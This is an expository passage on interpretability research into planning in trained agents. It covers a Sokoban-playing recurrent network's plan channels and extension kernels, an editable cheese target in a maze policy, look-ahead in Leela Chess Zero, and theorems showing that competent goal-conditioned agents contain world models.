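A policy network might learn to search inside its layers even though nobody programmed it to, because looking ahead can increase returns. Researchers have therefore examined the internal values of trained networks for a goal, a model or a *plan* (a representation of future actions). A network can contain one of these without the others.

### Sokoban and extra thinking time

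Most of this work uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse until each one stands on a target square. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so some mistakes are permanent, such as pushing a box into a corner. In the usual research version, walls enclose 8 by 8 squares with four boxes and four targets. The agent loses 0.1 for each step, gets a reward of 1 for pushing a box onto a target (and loses 1 for pushing it off again), and gets 10 for finishing the level. An agent that solves a level in 50 steps therefore gets a return of 4 + 10 − 5 = 9. If it traps the last box off target, it can never get the 10. When boards can be any size, Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which means that it is at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

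Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a recurrent network to play Sokoban in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), using an actor-critic method without a model. The observation shows the whole board, so the agent doesn't need memory to know where the boxes are, but recurrence gives it time to compute. The version that later researchers studied most, DRC(3,3), has three layers that each run three times before every move. Each layer's hidden state is a grid that matches the board, with 32 numbers for every square. A *channel* is one of these 32 numbers taken across all squares, like a map of the board. A layer updates each square mainly from its neighbours, using the same small grid of weights, a *kernel*, everywhere on the board.

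Guez and colleagues argued that this network plans. It rivalled agents with built-in planning, coped with different numbers of boxes, and solved more levels when given extra time before its first move. This extra time consists of *thinking steps*, in which the network receives the same observation again and the program ignores its chosen action. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that six thinking steps at the start raised the success rate by 4.7%, with a larger gain on levels with long solutions. On levels where placing the first box too soon can block the others, the agent without thinking steps placed it about four steps too early.

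The trained agent also seems to give itself extra time to plan. It often walks in a circle before it pushes anything, although every step reduces its reward by 0.1. Taufeeque and colleagues found that its internal plan changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times. When they trained the network with an extra "wait" action that had a smaller penalty than walking, the agent waited during some of these steps, but the total number of steps it spent circling or waiting stayed the same.

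None of this behaviour proves that the network plans. A network that only applied many rules of thumb might also do better with more rounds of local updates, because information takes several rounds to spread across the board.

### Reading the plan and changing it

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a DRC(3,3) network for 250 million steps and examined its internals in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They define a planning agent as one that forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions.

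To look for plans, they used *linear probes*, simple classifiers that try to read a particular piece of information from a network's internal values. For every square, one set of probes predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off that square, or "never" if it would not do so again. If $g$ is the list of 32 numbers that one layer holds for the square, the probe gives each of the five possible answers $k$ the score

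$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

and picks the highest. Other probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square.

A probe with 160 weights can hardly solve a Sokoban level by itself, so most of the answer must already be in the network. Bush and colleagues trained similar probes on the observation instead of the hidden state, and these did far worse. When they drew the hidden-state probes' predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, although some had gaps. The arrows describe moves that the agent has not yet made, so the network represents a plan.

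The evidence that the agent evaluates plans is less direct. In some examples, the arrows followed a short, blocked route, then changed to a longer one. In others, the plan changed which box would go to which target. When the agent had five thinking steps, the arrows predicted its later moves more and more accurately over the 15 extra rounds of computation. A search that improves its plan would produce this result, but so would a network that gradually settled on one route without comparing alternatives.

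The strongest evidence concerns the influence of plans on actions. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. They then changed the hidden state at chosen squares by adding the probe's own weights:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

They added the weights for "never" along the short route. At the start of the long route, they added the weights for the direction leading into it. They counted a success only if the agent solved the whole level by the long route. The two routes were for the agent in one group of levels and for a box in the other. The table shows the success rates on 200 levels of each type, with random weights of similar size as a control.

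| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe weights | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The control results varied widely between sets of random weights, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Still, the probe weights did better than the random weights in every layer. The researchers had marked only the start of the long route, so the network must have computed the rest itself.

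The plan also appeared in the network at about the same time in training as the benefit from thinking steps. Bush and colleagues compared copies of the network saved during the first 50 million steps of training. The more accurately probes could read the plan in a copy, the more additional levels that copy solved when given thinking steps.

The arrows tended to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, which resembles an algorithm called bidirectional search. If a solution takes ten pushes with three options for each, a search from one end may have to examine $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ sequences, while two searches of five pushes that meet in the middle examine only $2 \times 3^5 = 486$. Bush and colleagues saw this resemblance by watching examples, and they could not tell from their probes how the network extends a route or why it abandons one.

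### How the network builds its plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025, revised 2026), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues traced much of this process to particular weights. They found that probes were unnecessary because individual channels already hold the plan. For instance, a high value on a square in a "box right" channel means that the agent intends to push a box right from there. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 are *path channels*, which hold planned routes for boxes or for the agent. The other 37 include channels for the next move, channels that mainly mark the targets, and 21 that the researchers could not interpret.

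Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and others cover moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. This lets the network plan to push two boxes through the same square in different directions. The network holds the later push in a long-term channel until the agent has made the earlier one, then moves it to a short-term channel.

To test these labels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what a group of channels had carried over from earlier steps and recomputed the channels' values from a single observation. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. The number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference, since erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

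They also tried to change the agent's next action by editing channels. This worked in 86.3% of cases for the box channels and 53.2% for the agent channels. The agent channels affect the next action only when the agent is not pushing a box, which helps explain their lower success rate. The earlier probes for the agent's movements had succeeded only 20.7% of the time on ordinary hard levels.

The network builds a plan in four ways.

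1. *Starting.* Kernels that respond to the observation raise the path channels next to boxes and targets.

2. *Extending.* Other kernels lengthen each route by a square at a time. Let $R(x,y)$ be the strength of the plan to push a box right from column $x$ and row $y$, and let $D(x,y)$ be the same for down, with rows numbered from the top. In simplified form, the forward extension is
$$R(x,y) \leftarrow R(x,y) + w_1 R(x-1,y) + w_2 D(x,y-1)$$
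A push to the right from column $x-1$ takes a box to column $x$, and a push down from row $y-1$ takes it to row $y$. The kernel therefore contains the effect of each push. The weight $w_1$ is larger than $w_2$, so routes tend to go straight until something blocks them. Similar kernels extend routes backwards from the targets.

3. *Pruning.* Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The extension kernels carry these back along the route as well, which weakens it until another route can replace it.

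4. *Choosing.* Short-term channels for different directions suppress one another on the same square, so the strongest direction wins. When the researchers removed the connections between two such channels, both routes stayed active.

Suppose a box is on square 1 of a row and its target is on square 7. The agent has to push the box right from each of squares 1 to 6. The plan starts at squares 1 and 6, extends to 2 and 5 in the first round, and is completed at 3 and 4 in the second.

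In one larger test level, a route growing backwards from the target continued straight at a junction and hit a wall. The negative value at the wall spread back towards the junction, and a different branch took over and met the route growing from the box. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the negative values near the wall positive, the planned route went through the wall and the network did not find the solution. They repeated this edit on 512 levels, wherever a route was collapsing next to a negative value. It prevented the collapse in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones, where negative values also serve other purposes.

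This network therefore contains a plan and part of a model, which it uses to make the plan. The model is partial because the kernels represent only where pushes lead and what blocks them, while a complete model would predict the whole next board.

### A board sixteen times as large

The network had trained only on boards of 10 by 10 squares, including the outer walls. If it had memorised routes for those boards, it should fail on much larger ones. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the final layers, which accept only one board size, and the network then solved some larger levels. It failed on a 40 by 40 board, where its plan faded after 10 to 15 squares.

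They then multiplied the weights of the kernels that maintain and extend the plan by 1.2, without further training, and the network solved the large level. With a factor of 1.4, the plan got stuck in a loop. (The paper's main text says 1.4 worked, but its detailed account of the experiment says 1.2.) A hypothetical example shows why the factor matters. If each extension passed on 85% of a route's strength, only 0.15% would remain after 40 squares. A factor of 1.2 would raise 85% to 102%, enough to sustain the route, but a factor of 1.4 would raise it to 119%, so wrong routes would also grow stronger and become hard to prune.

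The mechanism also appeared in four other networks with the same design but different random seeds. All four had short-term and long-term path channels and similar extension kernels, and most showed the same suppression between directions. In the main network, this suppression had emerged after 19 million of the 2 billion training steps.

These replications don't show that other kinds of network plan in the same way. DRC(3,3) has an internal grid that matches the board, which suits a method that extends routes square by square. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent without recurrence and in a DRC agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment. Even for the main network, Taufeeque and colleagues cannot explain what determines when it switches between boxes, or why moving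 the agent by one square sometimes changes the whole plan.

### Does the Sokoban network have a goal?

The network usually chooses short routes because a short route connects its two ends sooner and then suppresses the other routes. A planner with the training reward as its goal would also prefer short routes, but because training penalised every step.

Taufeeque and colleagues distinguished between the two explanations by writing two unfinished routes into the hidden state, one 13 squares long and the other 7. The network chose the longer route when both were two squares from completion, but chose the shorter one when the longer had three squares left and the shorter had two. It therefore favours routes it can complete quickly and strongly, and does not compare their lengths.

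This is relevant to whether the network searches at all. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, predicting the outcome of each and selecting the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not do this, because they found no value for each plan. The mechanism they found later fits that conclusion, because routes compete through the strength of their channels on each square, and no part of the known mechanism adds up a predicted return for a complete plan. Pruning blocked routes does count as evaluation under the looser definition that Bush and colleagues use.

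The 2025 paper presents the network as the first known agent that is a *mesa-optimiser*, a term that Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for a trained system that itself pursues an objective by internal optimisation. There is good evidence that the network plans internally, but weaker evidence that it has an internal objective. Its plans start from the target squares, so moving a target changes the plan, but target positions varied throughout training, and a goal-conditioned policy that did no planning would also respond to them. The study found no separate record of the aim "boxes belong on targets" that a programmer could change, as they could change the planner's goal entry in the previous section.

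### A movable target in a maze and look-ahead in chess

Ulisse Mini and colleagues found better evidence of an editable goal in a maze-solving network, described in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner, as in the cheese mazes described earlier. When it was elsewhere, the agent went to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others.

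Mini and colleagues found eleven channels in the middle of the network that tracked the position of the cheese. By raising the values for a different square in these channels, they could often send the agent there without moving the cheese or changing the network's weights. Their control was incomplete, partly because the agent also tended to head for the corner.

The network therefore represents a target that influences where it goes, and researchers can move that target without retraining. However, the edit may work by making the network represent the cheese in the wrong place, in which case the agent still seeks the same kind of thing at a different location. The experiment also doesn't show that the network contains a plan or a model. Later layers could use the cheese's position to choose each move by learned rules, without representing the rest of the route.

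In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner and colleagues looked for future moves inside the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, run without its external search. In positions where the network favored a single line of play, a probe could predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal values with 92% accuracy. Changing the values on the square where that later move would end had an unusually large effect on the network's current choice. Some parts of the network also carried information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones.

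These results show a short plan that affects the next move, but not whether the network compares several lines of play, has a general model of how pieces move, or has a separate representation of winning. Jenner and colleagues chose positions in which look-ahead should matter, so the results also don't show how much the network's ordinary play depends on it. The chess result is weaker evidence about what networks can learn from reward, because Leela's network learned largely by copying the results of a search program, whereas the Sokoban network learned from reward alone.

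### Why competence at many goals requires a model

These studies show what particular networks learned. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent good enough at a wide range of goals must contain information about how its environment works, whatever its architecture or training.

People use "world model" for many different things. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) lists learned simulators, video generators and systems that predict observations and actions together, and notes that one can even view a policy as implicitly containing a model. Richens and colleagues define a world model precisely, as an approximation, with bounded error, of the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.

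Their environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. Its rules do not change, the agent sees the full state, and it is possible to get from any state to any other. The agent is a deterministic goal-conditioned policy. A goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, such as visiting one state and then another, or a choice between several sequences. The number $n$ is the goal's *depth*. The agent need not be perfect, but for every goal up to that depth its chance of success must satisfy

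$$P(\text{success}) \ge (1-\delta) \times P(\text{success of the best possible policy})$$

where $\delta$ is a failure rate between 0 and 1. The theorem states that, for $n > 1$, someone who can only observe the agent's choices can calculate an estimate $\hat{P}$ of every transition probability $P$, with an error of at most

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot is at a closed door with a stiff handle, and pressing the handle opens the door with probability 0.7. We don't know this probability and want to infer it from the robot's behaviour. We give the robot a goal with two alternatives, both of which require it to press the handle ten times and return to the closed door after each attempt. The first also requires the robot to begin with action A and the door to then open at most $r$ times. The second requires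 the robot to begin with action B and the door to then open more than $r$ times. The robot cannot influence how often the door opens, so the only decision that matters is which alternative to choose at the start. The binomial distribution gives each alternative's probability of success.

| $r$ | Chance of at most $r$ openings | Chance of more than $r$ openings | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
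| 5 | 15% | 85% | B |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | B |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | A |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | A |

An optimal robot switches from B to A at $r = 7$, which suggests a probability of about 7/10. With 100 presses, the switching point would give the probability to within about 0.01. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives the whole model.

The switch point is less certain for a less competent agent. If $\delta = 0.5$, the robot may choose the worse alternative whenever it is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. That allows either choice at $r = 6$ and $r = 7$, so the switch could come at 6, 7 or 8. Longer goals compensate for this uncertainty because the proportion of openings stays closer to its expected value. For $P = 0.7$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the theorem guarantees an error below 0.07 at depth 101 and below 0.007 at depth 10,001. Even with $\delta = 0.9$, the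 error bound at depth 101 is about 0.2.

The guarantee is less useful for rare events. If an outcome has a probability of 0.001, the permitted error at depth 101 with $\delta = 0.1$ is nearly 0.005, several times the probability. An agent can therefore meet the competence condition without encoding whether some rare outcomes are possible.

The depth of an agent's goals also matters. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for goals about the next state even if its choices reveal no useful bounds on the transition probabilities. Such an agent needs to know which action is best for each goal, but not how likely that action is to work.

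They tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not guarantee that the recovered models would be accurate. The models were still fairly accurate on average, and their error shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

### Agents that act at random or see only part of the state

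The proof assumes a deterministic agent that observes the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, provided $\delta$ is below one half. An agent that flips a fair coin between two alternatives always has at least half the best possible chance of success, so at $\delta = 0.5$ it could meet the condition without revealing anything.

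Cifuentes also shows that, for deterministic agents, simpler bets are enough. In each, the agent chooses between betting that an outcome will happen several times in a row and betting that it will fail to happen several times in a row. Suppose the outcome has probability $p = 0.3$. An optimal agent would bet on three failures in a row ($0.7^3 = 0.343$) over one success, but on one success over four failures in a row ($0.7^4 = 0.240$). From these two choices, we can infer that $p$ lies between about 0.28 and 0.32.

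The extension to partial observation is weaker than it sounds. An agent can reveal how an environment works even when every state looks the same, like the squares of the corridor, because the goals in the proof refer to the true states and the agent can achieve them without noticing. After its first choice, it can move at random until it has visited the right state often enough, since there is no penalty for taking a long time. It only needs to know which bet is more likely to succeed.

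Cifuentes points out that a time penalty might make the result false. If the goals referred only to observations, an optimal agent would not always need to know the true probabilities. For instance, when every state gives the same observation, the hidden state does not affect whether the agent meets such a goal. Which parts of a model the agent needs in less extreme cases is still an open question.

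### A model in the behaviour and a model in use

The theorem does not cover policies with a single task. The cart-pole policy, the racing drone and the CoinRun agent are not given a range of multi-step goals, so their competence doesn't imply that anyone could recover the rules of their environments from their choices. The theorem also doesn't cover the goal-conditioned table for the line of five squares, because its goals have a depth of only 1. For robots with fixed tasks, then, the theorem doesn't contradict Brooks's claim that useful robots can do without a model. The claim is harder to defend for an agent that can carry out almost any sequence of instructions, since the theorem shows that its policy must at least contain the information in a model.

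Even then, the agent may not use a model to choose its actions. A program could store the robot's answers to the door bets in a table, with B for every $r$ up to 6 and A from 7 upwards. We could recover the number 0.7 from where the entries change, but the program only looks up an entry and never predicts what the handle will do. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves that the policy contains a model, not that it uses the model for planning. For a large set of goals such a table would be enormous, so it is plausible that a network would learn something more compact, but the proof does not show this.

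To show that an agent uses the information inside it, researchers have to change that information and see whether the agent's decisions change to match. The Sokoban network passed this test when false values at a wall led it to plan a route through the wall. The network had only one task, so the theorem did not require it to contain a model, but training on reward still produced part of one.
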